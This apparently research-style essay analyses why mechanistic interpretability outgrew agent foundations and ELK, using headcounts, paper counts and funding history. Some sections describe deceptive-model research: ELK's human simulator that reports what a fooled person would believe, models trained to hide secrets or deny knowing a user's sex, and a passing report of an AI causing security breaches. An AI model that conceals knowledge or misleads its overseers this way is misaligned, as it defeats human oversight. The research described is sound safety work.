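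If Claude's share was all additional work, and the staff led as much work as they would have without Claude, output per person rose by about 35 per cent in six months. A company that had hired 10 per cent more people over the same period would appear to have an exponent of 4.1, even if no one had benefited from a new colleague. With no hiring, the exponent would be undefined, because the formula would divide by the logarithm of 1, which is zero.

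Cruder measures of output have become even less meaningful. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing Anthropic's securities filing, that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, but the company is very unlikely to have learned 45 times as much.

Analysts could count AI systems as part of N, but they have no agreed way to convert the systems into full-time equivalents. The same model can run as one copy or as thousands, and it may do a week's coding in an hour and then misinterpret the result. If analysts instead treat the systems as better tools, their contribution goes into A, where a change this large and sudden would hide any effect of the field's size.

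ICLR and ICML accepted 999 AI safety papers in 2026, more than all three conferences had accepted in 2025. Some authors presumably had AI systems run experiments or draft text, but we can't tell how many from the count. Researchers were already using coding assistants in 2024 and 2025, so the same problem affects those years to a lesser degree. The comparison between 2021 and 2025 is therefore probably the last for which the number of researchers is even a rough guide to how much work went into the field.

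## Other explanations of the growth

Mechanistic interpretability grew from about 15 people in early 2021 to between 150 and 300 full-time equivalents in 2025, while papers per researcher stayed roughly level. Most of the extra papers came from extra people, so the main question is why they joined.

The field may also have grown because language models became popular and free to download, machine learning grew as a whole, companies hired, researchers renamed what they were already doing, students liked the subject, and more people worried about AI. Anything that only attracts people raises N, the number of researchers, in the formula Y = A·N^β and is compatible with any value of β. Anything that helps each researcher get more done for reasons unrelated to the field's size raises A, which leaves less growth for increasing returns to explain. Renaming can add papers to Y without adding their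 authors to N, which makes returns look higher than they are.

### Language models that anyone could download

New language models may have caused the growth. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019. In 2023, Meta released its first Llama models and EleutherAI released Pythia, which it designed partly for interpretability research. Google released Gemma in 2024. ChatGPT had meanwhile made language models famous. If they did cause the growth, other research on the insides of models should have grown at the same time, including research by people who had never read an article on circuits.

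Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many NLP researchers who studied model internals had struggled to find an audience. Then transformers topped the rankings on standard language tasks, and people wanted to know how they worked. Interpretability papers at the two main NLP conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023. The wider literature on explaining AI grew faster still. In Web of Science, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 22 publications on "explainable artificial intelligence" from 2018 and 934 from 2022. They associate the growth of such research with transformers. ChatGPT can't have caused the growth up to 2022, since OpenAI released it only at the end of November that year.

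Mechanistic interpretability grew from about 15 people to about 80 between early 2021 and late 2023. It grew faster than the neighbouring NLP research partly because it started smaller. An extra 70 papers a year increased the NLP researchers' output by 78 per cent. The circuits project published nine articles in just over a year, so the same increase would have multiplied its output almost ninefold.

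Free model weights also probably did not start the growth, because GPT-2 small had been available to download for three years when Wang and colleagues published the name circuit. Jesse Vig's team had used GPT-2 for causal mediation analysis in 2020, so the model was already useful to people with a suitable method. The circuits researchers first needed an account of how attention heads work, which Anthropic's team developed on small models it had trained itself. Free models probably mattered more afterwards, when newcomers without a company's computers needed something to study.

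NLP researchers could download the same models, so the models alone can't explain why mechanistic interpretability grew faster. The models did make research easier, even for someone working alone, and that is a direct alternative to increasing returns as an explanation of the growth.

### The growth of machine learning

The conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 4,998 papers in 2022 and 12,249 in 2025, about 2.5 times as many. Interpretability made up 28 per cent of AI safety papers over the whole period. Assuming that it made up the same share in both years, the conferences had about 13 interpretability papers in 2022 and 210 in 2025. If interpretability had grown only as fast as machine learning as a whole, there would have been about 33 in 2025.

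The true figure for 2022 may have been lower than 13, because adversarial robustness was still the largest safety topic in that period. Interpretability overtook robustness in 2023 and had more than twice as many papers over the whole period to mid-2026, 657 against 298. The growth of machine learning doesn't explain why interpretability moved ahead, because larger conferences had room for more papers on both topics and robustness had a head start.

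Many other safety topics also grew. The same conferences accepted 457 papers on alignment training, and preprints on learning from human feedback rose about 70-fold between 2021 and 2025. Research on dangerous capabilities, monitoring and deception started from almost nothing and reached 142 papers in total. An explanation that applies only to interpretability, such as complementarity between work on features and work on circuits, can't account for growth across so many safety topics.

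### Company teams

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't seem to publish the sizes of their interpretability teams, and the headcount guess from late 2023 doesn't give separate figures for them. In an undated job advertisement, Anthropic called interpretability one of its "core research bets" and said its team was growing.

Author lists are a poor measure of team size, as the 25 names on Anthropic's 2021 paper on transformer circuits show. Eight people signed the December 2025 post by Nanda and colleagues announcing Google DeepMind's change of direction, but the team may have had other members. No comparable list covers everyone who worked on interpretability at OpenAI.

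If company money caused the growth, it should have arrived before the results, and at the start it did. Google and then OpenAI employed Chris Olah when very few people were interested in the subject. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the founders decided to make interpretability central to Anthropic and to concentrate on language models. They did so after the work on image circuits but before the work on induction heads, toy models of superposition and sparse autoencoders. The early results probably helped persuade them, and the company's money then paid for the later ones.

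Amodei's essay is good evidence of demand for interpretability research from the head of a leading company. He set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. He appealed to competitors' self-interest, writing that Anthropic would seek a commercial advantage from interpretability in industries where customers need explanations for decisions, and that rivals who didn't want this should invest more too. He also said the field needed many more academic and independent researchers.

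Amodei wrote that he had become more confident because of recent results on circuits and a test in which teams looked for a planted fault in a model, so in this case demand followed results. The essay also came too late to explain growth between 2020 and 2024, though it may have encouraged people to join afterwards. Amodei was also recruiting, and he ended his appeal to researchers by mentioning Anthropic's open positions.

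### Investors and Goodfire

The sequence is clearer for the start-up Goodfire. Longterm Wiki dates its founding to June 2024, a month after Anthropic described millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced the first investment that August, for tools to help developers find faults in AI systems. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports that the second round came less than a year after the founding and included money from Anthropic. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a third round, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) dates that announcement to 5 February.

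| Date | Amount raised | Recent events in the field |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Anthropic and OpenAI train sparse autoencoders on large models |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Anthropic publishes circuit tracing; simpler probes beat autoencoders at Google DeepMind |
| February 2026 | $150 million | Google DeepMind's team gives up ambitious reverse engineering |

Investors therefore invested after the field's best-known results, and disappointing tests didn't deter them. They may have had uses in mind other than the safety tasks on which the methods had done badly. Only $7 million of the $207 million arrived before 2025, so this money can't have caused much of the earlier growth.

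It may have mattered more since. According to Longterm Wiki, which isn't a strong source, Goodfire had about 39 employees in early 2026. Even if all of them did interpretability research, they would equal only 13 to 26 per cent of the field's estimated headcount for 2025. That is still a lot for a company less than two years old.

By late 2026, demand came less from new findings than from problems with AI systems. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for at least four times its February valuation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a programme to let independent assessors examine the alignment,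 safeguards and monitoring of its models. Goodfire is one of the four outside organisations taking part.

Companies paid salaries that brought more researchers into the field, which is compatible with increasing returns. They also gave their researchers computing clusters, engineers and access to private models, which would have raised output per person even if no other laboratory had worked on the subject.

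### How much of the growth was a new name?

Some of the growth may have come from researchers renaming their work. In 2024 Nathan Beniach asked whether mechanistic interpretability was "a sexier way of saying interpretability". If only the name changed, the number of papers using the term should have grown quickly while the number of papers on the same methods, under any name, grew slowly.

If papers under "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science had grown only as fast after 2022 as those on explainable AI, there would have been about 6 in 2024 instead of 23. The other 17 could reflect some combination of relabelling, the move from forums to academic venues, and real growth. Relabelling alone could account for all 17, which is less than 1 per cent of the number of papers on explainable AI in 2024, so very few researchers would have had to change their vocabulary.

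Relabelling can't explain the rise in work on sparse autoencoders, because the rise remains when older papers on sparse coding are included in the count. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that NLP researchers had a longstanding interest in sparse coding, and cite seven NLP papers from 2018 to 2023, or just over one a year. They also cite 11 pieces of follow-up work from roughly the year after Anthropic's first paper on autoencoders. Neither list is complete, and they chose the second to illustrate a burst of activity.

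Counting probing studies by method mostly adds papers to the early years. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eight probing studies of language models from 2016 to 2018, before anyone used the term "mechanistic interpretability". Many people now classify probing as mechanistic. A count that includes probing papers from 2024 but leaves out the ones from 2017 will therefore exaggerate the growth.

Some methods are hard to assign to either community. The *logit lens*, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, shows how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer. A researcher takes the activations h from a middle layer and multiplies them by W_out, the matrix the model normally uses at the end to score possible next tokens:

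z = W_out · h

The logit lens shows which token a model would predict if its remaining layers were missing. Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss it with the older literature on probes, while Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list it among mechanistic techniques. The same paper using the logit lens could therefore be counted as work on probes or as mechanistic interpretability.

The problem may still affect the conference figures, because an author could have moved a study of explanations into the AI safety category by describing it in more fashionable terms.

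Headcounts may also include some relabelled researchers. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* names 11 people working on the topic, including Yonatan Belinkov and Atticus Geiger, who both studied language models' internals before Olah's team did. Counting such people raises the headcount without anyone new having started research, but it has little effect on output per researcher as long as their papers are counted too.

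Relabelling affects β more when the relabelled researchers' papers are counted but the researchers themselves are not. Suppose a third of the 100 mechanistic interpretability papers from 2025 came from relabelled researchers who weren't in the headcount. Removing those papers lowers β since 2020–21 from between 0.8 and 1.0 to between 0.7 and 0.9. The one-third is a guess, but any correction of this kind makes increasing returns less likely.

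Relabelling can't have started the growth, because researchers had little reason to adopt the name until the field had attracted money and students. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are sceptical about the name, still credit the newcomers with much of the recent growth in interpretability research. Relabelling could account for most of the rise in the database counts, but it probably explains much less of the rise in headcount and very little of the early work on sparse autoencoders.

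### Students and a few individuals

Mechanistic interpretability was unusually attractive to beginners. In 2024 Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, said it was the subject that most excited researchers who had not yet started a doctorate. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention student societies at elite universities where people discussed it and the risk of human extinction over free meals. Amodei recommended it to academics because much of it has "the flavor of basic science" and doesn't need huge computing resources.

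Mechanistic interpretability also gave results that people could see. In a single day, a beginner could run GPT-2 small, remove an attention head and see the answer change. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge experiment made sense even to people who didn't know what an autoencoder was.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give nearly the opposite account, attributing the field's small size relative to the rest of explainable AI to the expertise and effort needed to reverse-engineer a complex model. Both accounts can be true, since a first result on a small model comes quickly, but the careful study of ten curve neurons took months.

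If appeal to beginners drove the growth, mechanistic interpretability should have attracted more of them than other safety topics did, even where nobody planned it. This happened at MATS, where the subject attracted a larger share of scholars than the organisers wanted. This explanation is compatible with increasing returns, but it could hide them, because an influx of inexperienced researchers lowers the average output per person at first.

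Individuals mattered as well, and the field's centre tended to move with them. The work on circuits went from Google to OpenAI to Anthropic with Olah. OpenAI later did important work on sparse autoencoders, but Anthropic had taken the lead. The same thing may be happening again on a smaller scale. OpenAI was considering paying billions of dollars for Goodfire, where Nick Cammarata's work interested Sam Altman. Cammarata used to be a researcher at OpenAI, as The Information noted.

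Neel Nanda's influence is easier to measure. The 50 people he had mentored at MATS by 2025 equaled between a sixth and a third of the field's headcount. That is an upper limit on the share of the field he had trained there, since some of them must have left or worked on something else. Some would also have joined the field without him. The figure leaves out everyone who learned from his software and guides.

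Mentoring is a form of complementarity, but this benefit came from one person's willingness to teach, so another field of the same size might not have had it.

### Worry about AI risk

Many newcomers came for reasons that had little to do with neural networks themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that arguments about existential risk had persuaded people from outside NLP, and sometimes from outside machine learning, to study language models. Those arguments became more widely known as the models improved.

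If worry about AI fully explained the growth, interpretability should have grown at about the same rate as the rest of AI safety. The number of technical AI safety researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, a rate equivalent to about 1.6-fold growth over two years. Mechanistic interpretability grew between 1.9-fold and 3.8-fold from late 2023 to 2025. The estimates come from different people who defined the fields differently, so the gap between 1.6-fold and 1.9-fold may not be real. Growth of 3.8-fold would mean that newcomers to AI safety strongly preferred interpretability, or that people already in AI safety were switching to it.

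Worry about AI may also make the field less secure. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe predicted that the alignment community might turn away from mechanistic interpretability, taking some researchers and generous funding with it. Google DeepMind's change of aims in 2025 was a small step in that direction. But Lindsey notes that the incidents of 2026 created a new need to investigate models.

### Which explanations compete with increasing returns

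NLP interpretability is the most useful comparison, because its researchers had the same free models and the same growing interest in language models, yet mechanistic interpretability grew faster. Worry about AI, company salaries, enthusiastic students and a smaller starting point could explain the difference without increasing returns. Increasing returns could also have contributed by making the field more rewarding to join, but output per researcher should then have risen, and there is little sign that it did. Free models, better software and relabelled papers would each have raised measured output, so the underlying β was more likely below 1 than above it.

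| Explanation | Prediction | Finding | Relation to increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns | Output per researcher rises with the field's size | Roughly level, before allowing for better tools | |
| Popular, downloadable language models | All research on model internals grows | It did, but mechanistic interpretability grew faster | Competes, because they help even a lone researcher |
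| Growth of machine learning | Interpretability's share of papers stays the same | Its share rose several-fold | Competes, but explains only a small part |
| Company money | Money arrives before results | Before most language-model results at Anthropic; after them at Goodfire | Salaries are compatible; computing and engineering support compete |
| Relabelling | Papers using the name grow faster than papers on the same methods | Likely in database counts, but not for early sparse autoencoders | Competes, because it can add papers without adding their authors |
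| Appeal to students | Beginners choose it over other safety topics | They did at MATS | Compatible, but may hide increasing returns at first |
| A few individuals | The field's centre moves with them | It followed Olah to Anthropic | Compatible, but the benefit depends on their time |
| Worry about AI risk | All of AI safety grows at a similar rate | All of it grew, and interpretability probably grew faster | Compatible |

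## Why agent foundations and eliciting latent knowledge stayed smaller

Worry about AI risk brought people into most parts of AI safety, but not in equal numbers. *Agent foundations* is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, agency and reliable reasoning are. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its trained answers would not reveal it. People discussed both subjects on the same forums as mechanistic interpretability, and both received funding at times, but neither grew much. The conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have accepted 27 papers on agent foundations since 2019, compared with 657 on interpretability.

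### Trusting a successor

One problem in agent foundations concerns an agent that can build its own successor. Suppose the agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms T, that an action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster copy that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the copy's future actions, because the copy will consider actions it never thought of. It does know that the copy will prove each action safe from T before taking it. To approve the copy, it therefore needs the following principle:

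if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe

T can't prove this in general. For example, because 0 = 1 is false, the sentence "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" holds only if T does not prove 0 = 1. A proof of that sentence would therefore show that T is consistent, or free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, from 1955, covers every other statement S: T proves "if T proves S, then S" only when T already proves S. The agent could therefore trust its copy only about actions it had already proved safe itself. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

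The agent can avoid the obstacle for a while by using stronger axioms than its successor. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and build T₂ from T₁ and T₃ from T₂ in the same way. An agent using T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent using T₀ can't approve a successor like itself, so the chain ends after three replacements.

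Current AI systems don't act by proving things, so the obstacle doesn't affect them directly. It matters to people in agent foundations because a natural account of careful reasoning fails at a simple task, which suggests the account lacks something. Anyone with the right training can check the proof, but no experiment shows whether the result matters for AI systems that people will build.

### MIRI's changes of plan

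Most early work on agent foundations came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI made the subject its main focus in 2013 and published a research agenda the following year. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) described the aim as "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. He listed *logical induction* among the results, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. He acknowledged that machine learning researchers weren't using it.

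In 2017 MIRI began a second programme, in which engineers would build software to test its researchers' intuitions. Soares called progress in this work "more scalable in researcher hours". MIRI could use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas before it had only known how to speed up its research by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician. The shortage of such mathematicians limited growth, even if each new one would have made the others more productive.

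Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most new results private by default. He feared that a good theory of alignment might help people build more powerful AI, and it could take years to find out whether it would. Researchers had also reported thinking more freely in closed sessions, and writing for outsiders took time although few of them used the work. He also listed drawbacks, most of which are losses of complementarity. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess recruits, get useful criticism and persuade donors, and outside researchers would lose the chance to build on its results.

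Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because agent foundations had been small during four years of open publication. Some of the work also stayed public. In 2018 MIRI was still recommending a research guide and a set of exercises by Scott Garrabrant to newcomers. MIRI also had money and planned to hire ten research staff in 2018 and 2019, but by late 2018 it had reported adding only two.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the software programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI (2024) dates the start of its retreat from alignment research to the same period. MIRI kept the agent foundations team at the same size in 2021 and 2022 without trying to expand it, then turned to policy and public communication in 2023.

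The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI praised its work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. In August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured funding. The decision about the team's future, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. Someone helping the former team find a new home reported that it had not yet settled on leaders or an agenda, and thought the most likely short-term solution was an umbrella organisation for individual researchers.

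When a field has reached critical mass, its researchers can usually find work elsewhere if one employer changes its priorities. When Chris Olah left OpenAI, interpretability research continued there and began at Anthropic. Agent foundations had depended so much on one organisation that experienced researchers had to look for a way to continue their work.

### Who was left in 2025

Arb Research gives no headcount for agent foundations in 2025 but names eight people, including Demski. Five of the eight have worked with Dovetail, a small group that Alex Altair started and that averaged about two full-time equivalents in 2024. It also ran a fellowship. Arb does estimate the size of three neighbouring topics:

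| Topic | Question | Full-time equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | How can an agent trust its successors? | 1 to 10 |
| Natural abstractions | Do different minds arrive at the same concepts? | 1 to 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | What would a full mathematical theory of aligned agents look like? | 3 |

Adding the eight named people and allowing for overlap gives a total of perhaps 10 to 30 people. The first edition of Arb's review, in 2023, put the learning-theoretic agenda at 2 full-time equivalents and natural abstractions at about 2, so there is no sign of rapid growth. Problems have also lasted a long time. Soares reported a solution to the original tiling problem in 2018, but Demski and James Payor were still publishing on versions of it in 2025.

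Alignment research in general has since gained new funding. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced that its Alignment Project had £27 million from several backers and had chosen its first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications. Theorists can get such grants, since the institute already gave some support to the learning-theoretic agenda in 2025, but most of the applicants presumably work on other things.

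### The diamond in the vault

ELK became a named problem in December 2021, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report describes a hypothetical AI system trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. People use its predictions to choose plans that lead to good outcomes, but some plans would only make the outcome look good on camera.

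Their main example is a vault with a diamond inside. An AI system, the predictor, takes a plan for running the vault and predicts the video from the vault's camera. To predict accurately, it has to keep track of what happens to the diamond, so its activations should contain that information even when the video doesn't show it. The researchers then train another component, the reporter, to read those activations and answer "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

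Two different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* finds the information about the diamond in the predictor's activations and reports it. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

| What happens | Video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond | An empty stand | No | No |
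| The thief takes the diamond and puts a picture in front of the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |

Training only on cases like those in the top two rows gives no reason to prefer the translator. Adding the bottom row may make things worse, because a person fooled by the picture would label the correct answer as a mistake. More sensors would help against this thief, but a more capable one could tamper with those too. *Prizes for ELK proposals* warns more generally that a search for any mapping from the AI's model of the world to a human's may find the simulator, and that nobody knows how to search for direct translation instead.

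*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes its main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise account of why eliciting latent knowledge is hard. ARC worked by playing a kind of game in which one person proposes a training strategy and another tries to describe a possible situation where it would fail. The game needs no computer, and an objection can come within minutes. But a strategy has to work in the worst case anyone can think of, so success on every existing network wouldn't be enough.

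### Prizes for ideas

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes to anyone who could get further in this game. According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry would earn at least $5,000 if it handled every counterexample already described, so that defeating it would take a new one. An idea ARC had not considered could earn $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or if breaking it required a new idea.

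*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains that the contest was mostly a way to find people to hire, since the Alignment Research Center (ARC) then consisted of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that they assessed 30 proposals from 25 people in a first round and awarded $70,000. The largest prize, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, who later worked on interpretability at Anthropic.

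Interest was much greater by the end of the contest. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

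Returns diminish when researchers converge on the same ideas. Suppose a problem suggests 20 natural ideas and each entrant comes up with one of them at random. Ten entrants would find about 8 different ideas, and 100 would find nearly all 20. Output would then rise only 2.5-fold for a tenfold rise in people, so β is about 0.4. In mechanistic interpretability, 100 newcomers could each study a different behaviour or model.

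The contest also tested whether money and publicity could create a field. Its $274,000 would have supported about 23 scholars on ten-week MATS stipends, which were $12,000 each in early 2024. ARC instead paid for short periods of work, after which most entrants presumably went back to what they had been doing. That was reasonable for an organisation looking for a few recruits, and ARC did recruit at least one entrant, Jacob Hilton, who had won money in the first round.

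### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then moved further into theory. It announced a paper on "formalizing the presumption of independence", an open problem it called central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge. Presuming independence means treating two things as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise, as people often do when they estimate.

Suppose a network fails only when two internal conditions hold together, and each holds on one input in 10,000. A researcher who tests a million inputs will see each condition about 100 times but probably won't see a failure. By assuming the conditions are independent, the researcher can still estimate that the network fails on one input in 100 million. If the researcher later inspects the weights and finds that one condition tends to cause the other, the estimate has to rise. ARC hopes to make *heuristic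 arguments* like this one precise, set rules for revising them, and have computers find them.

In the vault example, a heuristic argument might show that the predictor normally predicts a picture of a diamond because a diamond was there and nobody moved it. If it predicted the same picture for a different reason, a monitor could raise an alarm without anyone having to translate everything the predictor represents.

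This problem is more mathematical than the vault story and gives outsiders fewer ways to start working on it. The 2023 review found nothing public that year from ARC's theory team. For 2025, Arb estimated that 1 to 10 full-time equivalents worked on heuristic explanations, and listed five people and five outputs, including David Matolcsi's critique of obstacles in the agenda. Christiano had become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024.

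### The part that interpretability took over

ELK has a practical side, which is to find out what present models know but do not say. Collin Burns and colleagues gave experimenters a way to start in December 2022 with a method called *contrast-consistent search*. It looks for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, without labels for which is which. The researcher turns each question into two opposite statements, one for each answer. A probe assigns them probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true, and training reduces

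loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages probabilities of 0.5. The loss is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average about 4 per cent more accurate than asking the model.

But any property that flips between a statement and its opposite satisfies the formula, not just truth. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that if the text included a character's opinion, the method could pick out that opinion instead of the right answer. This small experiment on existing models produced a failure close to the one Christiano and colleagues had feared from the human simulator.

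Others began working on the problem because they already had the tools. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits ARC with the problem and notes that most researchers who want to know what a model has learned simply ask it. Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They could usually still find the correct answer by using linear probes on the middle layers.

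In 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word with the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. A follow-up used several kinds of secret. For example, one model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. An auditing AI tried to guess each secret using various techniques. Looking inside the model helped, but writing the opening words of the model's answer and letting it continue often worked better. Marks, who had won the largest first-round ELK prize, co-wrote the follow-up.

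These experiments leave out the hardest part of ELK, which is eliciting knowledge that people have no way to check. The researchers planted the secrets, so they could check every answer. But planted secrets make good small problems. Arb estimated that 20 to 40 full-time equivalents worked on extracting latent knowledge in 2025, several times its estimate for heuristic explanations. The part of ELK that suited experiments grew inside interpretability, while ARC kept the rest, so ELK stayed small partly because of how people counted it.

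### A theory that gained experiments

*Developmental interpretability* studies how structure forms inside a network during training. It is based on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, so it might have been expected to stay as small as agent foundations. A central result compares different solutions that a network could learn from n examples. Leaving out smaller terms, each solution has a score

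F = n·L + λ·ln n

L is the solution's average error per example. The *learning coefficient*, λ, measures the solution's effective complexity and is lower when many nearby settings of the weights work equally well. The theory favours the solution with the lowest F.

Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has an error of 0.09 and a λ of 50. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution is preferred because it has the lower score, 169 against 435. With 100,000 examples, the complex solution is preferred, with 9,576 against 10,115. The preference switches at about 43,000 examples. Researchers hope to detect such switches while a model is training, and perhaps to catch a dangerous ability as it forms.

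The formula describes an idealised learner that considers every possible setting of the weights, while ordinary training gradually adjusts a single one. Researchers therefore needed experiments to test whether the theory applies to real networks, and small models were available for these. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and colleagues looked for the predicted switches in Anthropic's toy model of superposition. Others studied how induction heads and similar structures form in small transformers. Both lines of work could use examples that interpretability researchers already understood. Timaeus, the main organisation in the area, also released a software library for estimating λ.

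Timaeus had about 10 full-time equivalents and $145,000 in funding in 2023, according to the first edition of Arb's review. For 2025, Arb gave a range of 10 to 50 full-time equivalents for developmental interpretability and listed 14 outputs. That category also includes people outside Timaeus who study how networks learn, so growth could be anything from none to fivefold. The programme still published more than most related theoretical programmes.

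### The same conditions in each programme

| Condition | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations | ELK at ARC | Developmental interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap experiments | Many, on small models | Very few | Very few | Many, on small models |
| Quick feedback | Often within hours | On proofs, not on their relevance | From expert counterexamples | On measurements, less on the theory |
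| Agreed small problems | Hundreds | A few hard ones | One large one, then harder parts of it | Some |
| Shared tools | Software and trained autoencoders | Guides and exercises | Little beyond the report | A software library and borrowed models |
| Openness | High, except for private models | Partial after 2018 | High at first, little public in 2023 | High |
| Mentors | Many, but too few for demand | A handful | A handful | A handful |
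| Money | Companies, charities and governments | Mostly MIRI until 2024, then grants | Enough for staff and prizes | Small grants at first |
| Fit with academic careers | Good from about 2024 | Poor | Poor to fair | Fair |
| Full-time equivalents, 2025 | 150 to 300 | Perhaps 10 to 30 | 1 to 10 | 10 to 50 |

Several of these conditions resulted from growth and may also have caused it. In early 2021 mechanistic interpretability had no TransformerLens, no academic workshop of its own and hardly any mentors. Training programmes such as MATS and ARENA took in large numbers of interpretability students after the subject had become teachable. But in early 2021 the field already had networks to experiment on and small questions that a newcomer could answer. These two differences came early enough to help explain why it grew larger than agent foundations and eliciting latent knowledge.

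Money and openness explain less of the difference in size. MIRI had money for ten hires in 2018 but struggled to find suitable people. ARC's report was public and its contest was open to everyone, yet its own line of research stayed very small. Doubling either budget would probably have led to more prizes or higher salaries before it brought in many more researchers.

Students need papers to build academic careers. Soares complained that AI had no venue for a paper whose result was that its authors had become less confused. He thought that by the time they could state what they had learned, it usually sounded obvious. Someone who finds a circuit can at least show a diagram and a measured effect.

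### Whether small means unsuccessful

Soares would not have accepted size as a fair test. He argued that a few people thinking in the right way often produce the decisive idea, citing Michael Faraday, whose hundreds of pages of laboratory notes on electricity and magnetism James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. He also thought that some confusions can't be cleared up until others have been. If so, ten more people wouldn't speed things up much, because most of them would be waiting for the same next step. This is a good argument for not judging agent foundations by its headcount, but a weaker one that the programme was succeeding, because we rarely hear about the small groups whose ideas led nowhere.

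Counts of papers also favour experimental work. Arb warns that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", and conference figures leave out the forum posts in which much of agent foundations appears. When Arb's lists include such posts, the small programmes look productive. Arb lists 6 outputs from 3 full-time equivalents for the learning-theoretic agenda, or 2 each, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 each for reverse engineering. Those outputs include web pages and short posts, so the comparison is very rough, but it does not support the idea that theorists each published less because there were fewer of them.

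A field can also grow in the wrong direction. Many researchers took up sparse autoencoders, for example, but these often performed worse than simple probes. A solution to ELK as ARC defines it would be worth far more than most of that work, but so far nobody has one. MIRI's leaders stopped backing agent foundations because they doubted it would produce results in time, not because it was small.

Four programmes can't show which condition mattered most. If each of the eight conditions in the table is either present or absent, there are 256 possible combinations, and these cases cover four at most. The conditions also tend to occur together. For example, a field with cheap experiments usually has quick feedback and publishable papers too. The cases aren't independent either, since interpretability researchers took up part of ELK, and developmental interpretability got its test models from interpretability.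 The cases were also chosen with the outcome already known. A fairer sample would include programmes that had cheap experiments and small problems but still failed to grow. Those are the hardest to find, because they leave few papers and nobody writes their history.
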